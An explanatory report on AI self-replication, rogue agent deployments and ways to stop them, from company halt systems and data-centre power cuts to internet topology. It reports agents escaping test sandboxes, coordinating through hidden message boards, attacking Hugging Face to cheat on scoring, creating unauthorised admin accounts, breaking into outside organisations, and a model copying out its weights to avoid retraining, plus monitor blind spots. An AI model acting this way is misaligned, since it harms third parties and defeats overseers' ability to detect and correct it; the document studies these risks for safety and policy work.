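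Air and colleagues also cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. In the growth model from the previous section, if each copy lasts ten days, the population grows as long as each makes slightly more than one new copy in that time, on average. Copying takes about an hour, so growth depends mostly on how long an agent has to search for each new target. Copies may also last less than ten days, because the owner of an expensive AI server has good reason to notice when someone else is using it.

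A closed model might also spread by teaching a new model to imitate it. Air and colleagues suggest that a rogue system might do this to fit onto cheaper hardware. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) tested several ways for a model to reproduce and found that small models can replicate and evolve, with selection improving them over generations. For large models, replication by teaching is still technically and economically infeasible. A large model would therefore need its own weights to spread. Without them, it could only install another model's, as the Claude agents did.

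### What agents do when nobody asks for a copy

Palisade told its agents to replicate, so its experiment measured their ability to do so, not their inclination. The same is true of the tests that the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published in 2025. Its benchmark, *RepliBench*, has 86 tasks in 20 families and divides replication into four parts: obtaining resources, getting hold of the model's weights, installing a copy on new hardware and keeping it there for a long time. The five models tested posed no credible threat of self-replication, but they succeeded at many components of the process, and models were improving quickly.

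The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of RepliBench's 20 task families, but it had ten tries at each task and needed to succeed only once. A model that succeeds just 7% of the time on a single try would reach 50% by that measure. A rogue agent might get ten tries at renting a server, but probably not at stealing weights from a company that was watching. RepliBench also scores the parts of replication separately, whereas Palisade required one agent system to complete a whole sequence. RepliBench does cover raising money and staying installed, though, which Palisade left out.

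*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tests whether agents copy themselves when their instructions never mention replication. It places them in a realistic computer cluster and gives them ordinary jobs, such as keeping a service running under heavy load. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) uses the same kind of cluster, and more than half of the models in it tried to replicate under operational pressure.

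That result is less alarming than it sounds, because an engineer with an overloaded service would also start more copies of it. The agents had permission to use the cluster, and the copies stayed inside it, where its operator could stop them all by changing one number. The test still shows that replication can come from an ordinary goal, without any drive to survive. Replication would matter more if an agent made copies where its operator had no control, or made far more copies than the job required.

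Tests for a motive to escape have had mixed results. Air and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control group. UK AISI, by contrast, reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, though success rates on its replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

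Despite these rising scores, two leading developers now give replication less weight in their safety rules. In 2026, Anthropic dropped autonomous replication from its list of abilities that would require stricter safeguards. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so a high score no longer delays a release.

### Starting a rogue deployment and keeping it alive

An agent inside an AI company can find chips and model weights there without breaking into a distant server. From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR studied whether agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored those models.

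METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it highly robust against a company's efforts to find and stop it. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust in the coming months.

80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains that companies train agents to solve hard problems by whatever means they can find, and the agents often cheated flagrantly on METR's hardest tasks. METR thought an agent might take extra computing power for the same mundane reason, to finish a job.

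METR depended on the companies' cooperation. Any company could have quietly withdrawn from the study before approving the release of its own information, and METR omitted some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor important to its conclusions. These conditions are more likely to have hidden problems than exaggerated them. METR stood by its findings, and a real case to compare them with occurred within two months of the report's publication in May.

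### The OpenAI agents in Hugging Face's systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models with reduced safeguards, including a research model it did not plan to release. The test gave each agent a piece of software to attack, and some of the tasks were impossible. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but some found a way to leave messages for one another in a service that supplied software packages, then used flaws in that service to reach the internet.

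According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during test runs. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for public use. They were mostly looking for clues about how the test was scored, so that they could cheat. OpenAI had authorised the test runs, so this was not a rogue deployment in METR's sense, but nobody had authorised the agents to cooperate or to attack Hugging Face.

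The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to some systems and took passwords and private data. They also left a program that fetched new commands every five seconds. This was closer to a botnet than to self-replication. The program let agents at OpenAI control the servers remotely, but it had no model of its own, so it could not have decided what to do next without them. OpenAI's technical report on the intrusion does not mention any copy of a model's weights on Hugging Face's machines.

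Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits an AI-assisted monitoring system that connected several warning signs. The company closed the flaws, removed the agents' access, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the passwords, all without knowing whose agents they were. Activity on the message board had already peaked on 11 July. It fell after many of the agents' runs ended early the next day, and METR could not establish why so many stopped at once.

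OpenAI had missed several chances to act. One of its teams saw agents using a message board in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to a test run, but they advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents' activity crashed the package service on 4 July, OpenAI cleaned up and rebuilt the service, which also erased the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had built another board by a different method. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the first board or understand how important the messages were.

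Another alarm, on 19 July, led OpenAI to discover the full extent of the problem. By then, agents had gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems. Some of them ran on a different model and had regained that access with keys and code that earlier agents had left in shared storage. Later agents could use these even if the earlier ones were no longer running.

Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it stopped the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and connected its findings with Hugging Face's. By 23 July staff had reported that every job using the research model's family was shut down, and OpenAI had locked away the weights. Although the model had never left its control, OpenAI took six more days, until 29 July, to find and shut down the last version, which had been running with little traffic.

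### The four Claude incidents

Nine days after OpenAI's public disclosure, Anthropic announced three similar cases, having reviewed its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models that gained unauthorised access to three organisations during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left them connected.

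Anthropic later announced a fourth case, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It happened in January, but nobody recognised it until August. The first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did and wrote) but missed the relevant set. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. The package spread to other machines, but the model didn't. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target of the same name, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

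An internal research model also broke into outside accounts, but stopped when it identified them as real. Its stopping may have been luck, because when Anthropic restarted the model from earlier points in the same run, it usually continued the attack.

In every run, one instance of Claude worked alone for about 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with other agents, hide evidence or pursue any goal beyond the exercise, and it describes no copy of a model outside the company's control. It has since built monitors that can block such actions as they happen, and they reliably caught the same behaviour in tests. Another monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to classify the attack as a simulation.

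Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) summarises a separate case that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

In the Hugging Face intrusion and the four cases Anthropic found, the developer still had control of the model and could have stopped it, but neither company understood in time that there was something to stop. Sourbut calls this problem imperceptibility. It can delay a shutdown even when the shutdown mechanism works perfectly.

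### Models that nobody can recall

OpenAI could lock away its research model because it held the weights, but Alibaba cannot do the same with Qwen3.6-27B, the model that crossed four countries in Palisade's experiment. Alibaba can take down the public page or release a safer version, but it cannot delete the file from other people's disks, see who is running the model or refuse those users' requests. Users can also retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous tasks.

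Hugging Face's response to the July attack shows why people value open-weight models. Its staff first asked commercial models to help analyse the attackers' commands, but the providers' safety filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers, so they blocked the requests. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers. No provider could block them, and they did not have to send the stolen passwords in the records to another company. An attacker could also run GLM-5.2 without a provider blocking the requests.

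The public file also makes it easier for an agent to start again, because it would stay online even if every running copy were removed. In some of Palisade's runs, agents downloaded Qwen's weights from Hugging Face's public site instead of copying them from the first machine, although nobody had suggested it.

Almost everybody who downloads an open-weight model uses it for ordinary work. These models can't be recalled once released, but so far they have also tended to be weaker than the best closed models. The closed models' lead can be short. On Palisade's task, Qwen3.6-27B did much better than Claude Opus 4, released a year earlier, and matched GPT-5.4, which was two months old. OpenAI expects that many models from other developers, including open ones, will soon be about as capable as those that attacked Hugging Face. If agents using such an open model ran on private computers in many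 countries, no company could stop them all by shutting down its own jobs, as OpenAI did in July.

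## Could authorities cut off particular data centres?

If officials know which company is running a dangerous model and the company cooperates, it can probably stop the model quickly. If the company can't or won't act, American officials have no fast legal way to cut off the data centre. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Climate Solutions Lab at Brown University, explains why. It considers only the powers of American authorities, and only a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable hardware. It leaves out the worst emergencies, in which people might quickly disregard the legal obstacles.

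### Six ways to stop a system

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder, in which the "developer" is the company that made the model and the "deployer" is the company that puts it into use.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the system | Developer, deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
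| 2 | Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its passwords and keys | Developer, cloud company | The agent has accounts or keys that no person knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are already running on machines outside the developer's control |
| 4 | Shut down the data centre | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
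| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect the data centre | Companies that carry or exchange internet traffic, and the building's operator | Many private companies must act, one missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| 6 | Cut off grid electricity | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

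Cancelling a key may affect only one agent, while cutting a building's power affects everything inside it. Colgan and colleagues treat the power cut as the last resort because it is the least precise and most costly measure. They also see signs that the earliest measures can fail. Agents in tests may be able to get around monitoring, and some have acquired accounts their operators did not know about, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

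Officials would consider cutting the power only if all milder measures had failed. Those measures could fail because the developer refuses to act for commercial or legal reasons, or is unable to act. The AI system might be using the developer's passwords and monitoring against it, or people might take too long to agree that they had lost control of the system.

The five milder measures could all fail together. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system could cause several of these failures itself, by deceiving or coercing the people in charge or by sending them false monitoring data. An AI trying to avoid shutdown would try to cause all five at once. If each measure had a 30% chance of failing, the chance of all five failing could therefore be higher than the roughly 0.2% expected if the failures were independent.

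### The agent in the leased data centre

Colgan and colleagues imagine a developer that licenses a closed model to a mid-sized firm, which trains it further and turns it into an agent for commercial hacking work. The firm runs the agent on leased machines in a colocation data centre, a building where many companies rent space. The licence governs what the firm may build and sell, but the developer can't shut the agent down because the licence gives it no control over the finished agent or its hardware.

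Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates more accounts for itself under the firm's verified billing arrangement, so nobody has a complete list of what it can access, and cancelling the known passwords would not cut off all its access. It starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees, and it adapts faster than the victims' security staff. It also gives the firm false records, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

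No step in this story is far-fetched after the incidents of 2026. The licence is probably the least typical detail, since developers of closed models usually run them on machines they control. But the same problem arises more easily with an open-weight model, which the firm could download.

The data-centre operator could still turn off the leased servers, which would be the simplest solution. But to the operator, the firm is an ordinary customer who pays its bills. An operator who cut it off because of a stranger's warning might expect to be sued. A court order would remove that worry, and Colgan and colleagues think the courts are the realistic route when private companies will not act voluntarily. However, the agent would remain inside the hospitals' systems while the judge considered the request.

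### What happens when the grid power goes off

Authorities might be able to bypass all these companies by ordering the electricity cut, but Colgan and colleagues identify five problems that could undermine such an order, including difficulty finding the agent, backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties.

Officials have to know which building to cut off. If the agent runs on its own copy of a model, they need to find the building with the chips. An agent stored as text files may be on a cheap rented computer in one city while the model it uses runs in another. Cutting power to the rented computer stops the agent only until somebody restarts it from its files elsewhere. Cutting power to the building where the model runs also stops every other customer's work there.

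Even if officials cut grid power to the right data centre, its machines may stay on. A data centre usually has batteries that take over immediately, followed by generators that can run as long as they have fuel. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Backup systems are designed to work this way whether a storm or a government order causes the outage. To turn off the generators too, officials would need physical access to the site or the help of the operator, who could turn off the servers directly.

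Backup power can fail. Malik (2026) reports in *AI's Volatile Power Demand Is Damaging Its Own Data Centers* that sudden swings in power demand at AI data centres make batteries, generators and cooling systems malfunction or wear out. Some sites might therefore shut down soon after losing grid power. But officials could not know in advance which ones, and the generators at a well-maintained site could keep an agent running for many hours.

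The most important obstacle may be legal. According to Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026), American power grid rules do not provide for disconnecting an industrial site in a sudden emergency of this kind. The people who wrote them did not imagine that a program running in one building could endanger people thousands of miles away. Officials might eventually get a court order, but a rogue agent could copy itself elsewhere first.

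In the growth model, if each copy makes one new copy every 10 days on average and a court takes two weeks to act, a single copy will have become about four by the time the power goes off. An order that names one building would miss the other three copies. Colgan and colleagues accept that their analysis covers only agents that cannot quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. They consider cutting the power unlikely to work if an agent can move faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

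Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. He recommends preparing for the impossible cases by investing immediately in resilience, to limit what an AI could attack. A faster court order would help only in the costly cases, where control can still be regained.

### How many sites could run a dangerous model

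Colgan and colleagues note that running a model requires far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run a dangerous system are more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could train it. Training involves processing an enormous quantity of text and repeatedly adjusting every weight, while a running copy processes only the text of its current task and doesn't change its weights.

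A rough calculation shows the size of the difference. Suppose a developer trains a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so the total is:

6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 35,000 chips would need about 100 days to train the model. Anybody with a single server containing eight similar chips could then run a copy of the finished model, and the training hardware could run more than 4,000 copies.

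Electricity use differs just as much. A site with 35,000 chips might draw 50 megawatts, roughly as much as 40,000 American homes, so the local utility certainly knows about it. An eight-chip server draws about 10 kilowatts and could run in the back room of an ordinary business. A list of the sites that can train the largest models would be short and fairly easy to compile, but it would miss most of the places where a stolen or open-weight model could run.

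Authorities might be able to stop a networked AI without stopping everything else, because a few large cloud and AI companies own a great many of the scarce high-end chips. As long as nobody has stolen a closed model's weights, shutting the model down at the companies running it would stop every copy. Those companies could do this without turning off whole data centres, and leave banks' and hospitals' programs there running.

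The supply of new chips is even more concentrated. PauseAI's *Building the pause button*, from a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, explains that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. The machines cost about $200 million each and have remote kill switches, mainly in case China invades Taiwan. Stopping them would limit the number of chips that a networked AI could eventually use, but wouldn't turn off any existing chips.

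A targeted shutdown may reach most of the capacity and still leave a lot available. Suppose, for illustration, that the world has 20 million high-end chips and that five companies own 80% of them. If all five refused to run a dangerous open-weight model, the other owners would still have four million chips, enough for 500,000 copies at eight chips each. An agent could use only the chips it managed to rent or break into, so the real number of copies would be much lower. In the growth model, shutting the agent out of the largest companies would lower r by making suitable machines harder to find. That could make the number of copies shrink, even though thousands of possible hosts remained.

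### The halt systems that companies have built

The companies that own the chips and weights can act without a court order, so the speed of their controls matters a great deal. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that companies are building layered controls to detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and cut off the resources those agents need.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI introduced a monitoring program that reads its agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI thinks the program would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It wants shutdowns for severe problems to eventually happen without human involvement.

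The new arrangements soon failed. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to be offline found it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

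OpenAI responded by stopping training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) notes that this was the company's second pause in less than three months and the safeguards it had announced on 18 August had evidently been insufficient. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI did not resume training the model that had escaped and planned to start a new run instead.

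OpenAI also rebuilt the training environment to work offline and had its strongest models attack it. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes what these models discovered about escaping from isolated virtual computers, finding new routes to the internet and communicating between tasks that were meant to be separate. This is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but it can only find those the models are able to exploit.

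By early November OpenAI had added a central halt system. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes how it tracks the company's research jobs and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), gives more detail on how it works:

1. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model under training and looks for problems.
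2. If it finds a serious one, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped.
3. The next time the job asks a model to produce output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. The software finds the mark and refuses the request.

The stop can take up to 35 seconds because the software keeps a temporary record of recent permissions and does not check with Control Room every time. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

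Control Room is also designed to fail closed. If it breaks down, or if somebody turns it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until the system is working again. An agent therefore could not keep itself running by attacking Control Room. A fault stops the work, whereas an orchestrator that replaces every missing copy would restart it. This design also means that an attacker could disrupt OpenAI's research by disabling Control Room.

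The halt time covers only the last part of a shutdown. On 20 September, the alarm took up to 15 minutes, acknowledging it took another three, and the failed shutdown took about 150. A working Control Room could have cut the total from 168 minutes to about 19 if somebody had given the order as soon as they saw the alarm. But in the Hugging Face case, staff had seen warning signs for weeks without understanding them, so a faster switch would have changed little.

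OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news summary, reports that a training job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. Control Room covers all of OpenAI's most advanced research jobs but not its public models, which OpenAI has separate ways to withdraw.

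Anthropic has concentrated more on whether one AI can recognise another's sabotage. According to Axios, researchers tested the monitor for Claude Opus 4.6 by running it ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. It caught eight attacks every time and missed 20 every time. If it had a 50% chance of catching any attack on each try, it would almost certainly have caught all 40 at least once. This suggests that the monitor cannot detect certain kinds of attack, so running it again would not help much. METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

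Other companies sell controls to businesses that use agents. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, offers Agent Kill Switch, which lets an operator stop one request, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company's account. It also blocks the passwords and keys the agent needs. Salesforce promises that the stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That may be true for the accounts the product manages, but the agent in the leased data centre had created other accounts.

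Companies could also practise shutdowns. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes completely shutting down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months, with penalties for companies that don't take part. The September failure is a good argument for drills of some kind. OpenAI had monitoring, an automatic shutdown and a rule for staff, but an agent was already loose when the company discovered that the shutdown didn't work.

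### Who may order a stop

A US government order has already led a company to withdraw leading models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study, cites a news report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Access returned in stages until 1 July, after Anthropic trained a filter to block the method of bypassing safeguards that had worried the government.

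The episode shows that officials can act quickly against a company that obeys them, but it is less useful as a model for stopping a rogue AI. The government used an export control, which governs who may access a technology, and published neither the order nor its legal basis. Anthropic contested the order but was able to comply because it controlled the service. An order to block users would not by itself have stopped a copy running on another company's machines.

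Two members of Congress have proposed a more direct power. *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene when a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that developers would also have to build in a way to slow, suspend or turn off any model that acts as an agent, and would have to preserve records after an incident.

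Congress had not enacted this or any other federal system for stopping AI when Perez completed the study in early October. The bill will lapse if it does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, although its sponsors could reintroduce it.

Critics doubt that a mandatory switch would make anyone safer. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that the bill would cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. A switch that works on every powerful model would be valuable to an attacker. Colgan and colleagues instead object that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. In their imaginary case, an order to the developer would achieve nothing because the developer had no control over the agent.

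Perez examined about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI to find out what had been missing in practice. Two language models from different companies independently classified the incidents under rules that Perez had fixed in advance. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents left after screening, nobody had stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, cases of economic, social and information harm mostly lacked legal authority or an institution to use it, while cases involving physical harm or AI agents mostly lacked the technical ability to stop the system.

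Colgan and colleagues emphasise legal obstacles even for agents, but they ask about electricity, which a utility already has the equipment to disconnect, whereas Perez asks about any kind of stop. Both could be right if an agent is hard to stop through software and there is no quick legal procedure for cutting off its power. Perez's figures also depend on language models judging what people could have done in each case, which is difficult even for a human investigator with access to the evidence.

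Existing laws would not help much. Perez examined 40 laws and other policy documents from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements to stop AI systems in only seven. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires a "stop" button or something similar on high-risk systems, but does not specify who may press it or when. None of the 40 fully explains how several companies should coordinate a stop, what evidence they must keep or when the system may start again.

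People may also fail to use a stop button that exists. Perez describes an accident at a railway station near Boston in February 2026, when a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his clothing caught in the steps. People passed him for more than 20 minutes, and nobody pressed the marked stop button nearby. He died ten days later. The danger was visible, and anybody was allowed to press the button and could do so without expertise. An employee who notices something odd in an AI agent's records has a much harder decision, and may not be sure it is theirs to make.

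Perez recommends emergency powers over data centres and other infrastructure, access to the evidence for regulators and independent evaluators, and a legal duty to maintain a working way to stop an agent at each point where someone could halt it. These measures would shorten the legal delay that Colgan and colleagues describe. Perez also wants safeguards in case the stop fails, since failures are normal in complicated systems.

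### Chips that need a licence to run

Some researchers propose building an off switch into the chips. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed AI chips that work only with a valid operating licence. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes a similar chip, with a small extra processor that holds a digital certificate. A regulator would renew the certificate periodically and could revoke it if somebody let a dangerous model run out of control. The chip could also disable itself if anyone tried to modify it.

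Licensing chips this way would avoid several of the problems with a power cut. A chip would stop when its certificate expired, even if officials did not know where it was, the operator refused to cooperate, or the site had its own batteries or generators. However, hackers would have a strong reason to attack the licensing system, and HotHardware warns that repressive governments could use it to shut down projects they disliked. Refusing to renew a large block of licences might also stop a lot of ordinary work, depending on what else ran on those chips.

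Versions of the technology exist, but Axios reports that they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to get around them, and that countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate so that all such chips included them. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, are less optimistic about the state of the technology. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and they rate how ready each possible control is for use:

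| Control | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments through makers and distributors | High |
| Inspecting data centres periodically | High |
| Restricting chips at the data-centre level, for example with kill switches or limits on the links between chips | High |
| Gathering AI chips into a small number of registered data centres | Medium |
| Chips that report their own location | Low |
| Chips with built-in controls on how people use them | Low |
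| Monitoring or restricting consumer computers | Low |

A "high" rating means that no technological hurdle remains, and a "low" rating means that not even a working prototype exists. The ratings date from 2025 and are preliminary. They suggest that governments could do a lot with inspectors and delivery records before anyone perfects a licensed chip. The main difficulty with those measures is political, because another country has to let the inspectors in.

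Licensed chips would also take years to replace the existing ones. Barnett and colleagues cite a forecast that the world's AI computing capacity would grow tenfold in two years. At that rate, if every new chip needed a licence from the first day, the older chips would provide only about a tenth of the total after two years. But nearly all of them would still exist, and they could still run very large models.

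In an emergency, governments would have to use whatever controls existed. Barnett and colleagues outline a plan called "Last-minute Wake-up" for a world in which leaders do little until AI has caused substantial harm. Governments would first respond to the emergency, then set up worldwide monitoring of computing. They might turn the chips off completely or allow approved work to continue, depending on how well they could verify what each data centre was doing. They might also have to restrict existing models, ban some research and prevent the release of more model weights.

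Barnett and colleagues hope that such a plan could leave personal computers alone. They make an exception if sufficiently advanced models have already spread or if dangerous models need very little hardware. Most of the danger would then no longer be in a few large data centres, and officials would have to consider graphics cards in private homes, where they have the fewest controls ready.

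## Could the whole internet be switched off?

Nobody today has the means to switch off the whole internet. Governments can disconnect their own countries, and a large international effort could slow or break much of the world's traffic, but some connections would almost certainly survive. Copies of an AI would also keep running on computers that had lost their connection. Vermeer (2025), a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, considers three last resorts in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He doubts that a global internet shutdown, nuclear electromagnetic pulses or AI programs sent to fight the rogue AI would work reliably.

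### How the internet holds together

The internet is thousands of separate networks, owned by internet providers, companies, universities and governments, that follow common rules for passing data to one another. The network engineer Dewayne Hendricks told io9 for its 2012 article *Could someone really destroy the whole Internet?* that there is no such thing as "the" internet. Vermeer puts the number of networks at about 200,000, which is probably too high, since fewer than 100,000 are active at any one time.

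When somebody in Lisbon opens a web page stored in Tokyo, the data may cross half a dozen of these networks, and no central office plans the journey:

1. The person's computer looks up the site's name in a worldwide directory, the domain name system, and receives a numerical address.
2. The network in Tokyo has already announced to its neighbours that it can reach that address. They have told their own neighbours, and so on around the world.
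3. Each network has routers, machines that use these announcements to choose where to send the data next.
4. If a link on the way fails, the routers beside it withdraw the route, and other routers choose a different one.

Networks pass data to each other at exchange points, which are sites where many of them connect, or over private links between two companies. Nearly all traffic between continents goes through undersea cables, and satellites carry a little. Vermeer collected these counts in 2025:

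| Part | What it does | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange points | Let many networks pass traffic to one another in one place | More than 1,000 or 1,500, depending on who is counting |
| Undersea cables | Carry over 99% of traffic between continents | More than 600, including planned ones |
| Root servers | Hold the top level of the directory | 13, which 12 organisations run from nearly 2,000 copies |
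| Private links | Connect two networks directly, or one company's own sites | No public count |

The internet is less evenly spread than these totals make it look. A few exchange points carry a disproportionate share of the traffic, and several cables often come ashore at the same place. Some countries have almost no backup connections. Tonga lost nearly all contact with the outside world in January 2022, when a volcanic eruption broke its only international cable.

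The directory has only 13 root servers. If they all stopped, Vermeer expects that it would take about a day for most lookups to fail, because other computers all over the world keep copies of the directory's recent answers. Even then, the cables and routers would still work. People would struggle because they remember names, but a program with a stored list of numerical addresses could carry on.

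### Would losing a few hubs break it?

Having many parts doesn't protect a network much if most of the paths between them run through the same few. In 2000 the physicists Albert, Jeong and Barabási reported in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* that the internet had this weakness. They compared two kinds of artificial network, each with 10,000 points and 20,000 links. In one kind, all the points had roughly the same number of links. In the other, most points had only a few links and a small number of hubs had many, because each new point was more likely to link to a point that already had a lot.

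Networks of the second kind are known as scale-free. The share of points that have k links is roughly proportional to:

k^(−γ)

Earlier measurements had put γ at about 2.5 for the internet. At that value, points with 200 links are between five and six times rarer than points with 100, but they do exist. By contrast, a network with evenly spread links has practically no points with many times the average number of links.

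The physicists removed points and measured the average number of steps between those that remained. When they removed 5% of the points at random from the scale-free network, the average did not change, because nearly all the lost points had few links. When they removed the 5% with the most links, the average doubled. In the evenly linked network, it made little difference which points they removed.

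They then ran the same test on a map of 6,209 of the internet's networks. Removing a random 2.5% of them did not change the average path length, but removing the best-connected 2.5%, or about 155 networks, more than tripled it. Removing about 3%, again starting with the best-connected, broke the map into fragments. If the real internet behaved like this, removing fewer than 200 networks would break it apart, and Warwick would have been wrong to call it too big to switch off.

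Internet engineers objected that the real hubs, the routers with the most connections, are at the edge of the internet, where losing one cuts off its own customers and hardly anyone else. Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, point out that a router can process only so much data per second, so it can serve either many slow connections or a few fast ones. Local providers use routers with many slow connections to collect traffic from homes and offices. Long-distance routers have a few very fast connections, partly because long cables are expensive.

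Doyle and colleagues show that two networks can have exactly the same number of links at each point and still be very different. To tell such networks apart, they multiply the numbers of links at the two ends of each link, d₁ and d₂, and add up the results for the whole network:

s = sum of (d₁ × d₂) over all links

The total is large when hubs are joined to other hubs in the middle, and small when they are at the edge. Dividing it by the largest possible total gives a score of at most 1. A toy network with its hubs in the middle scored 1, while one that copied the layout of Abilene, an American academic network, scored 0.34. The Abilene-like network could carry more than 100 times as much traffic, because the hub network's central hubs jammed. Even after losing many of its most important routers, the Abilene-like network carried more than the undamaged hub network.

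*Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs* (Li, Alderson and colleagues, 2005) attributes the belief in central hubs to loose definitions. Researchers had never agreed on exactly what "scale-free" meant, so it was easy to go from "some points have many links" to "those points hold the network together". *Mathematics and the Internet* (Willinger, Alderson and Doyle) found a more basic problem in the data. Researchers had mapped the routers with a tool that lists the addresses data passes through. One router has several addresses, so it can appear on the map as several routers. Some providers also use technology that hides their internal equipment, so a network spanning a whole country can look like one router with an enormous number of connections. The people who collected the original data had warned about many of these limits, but most later papers did not cite them.

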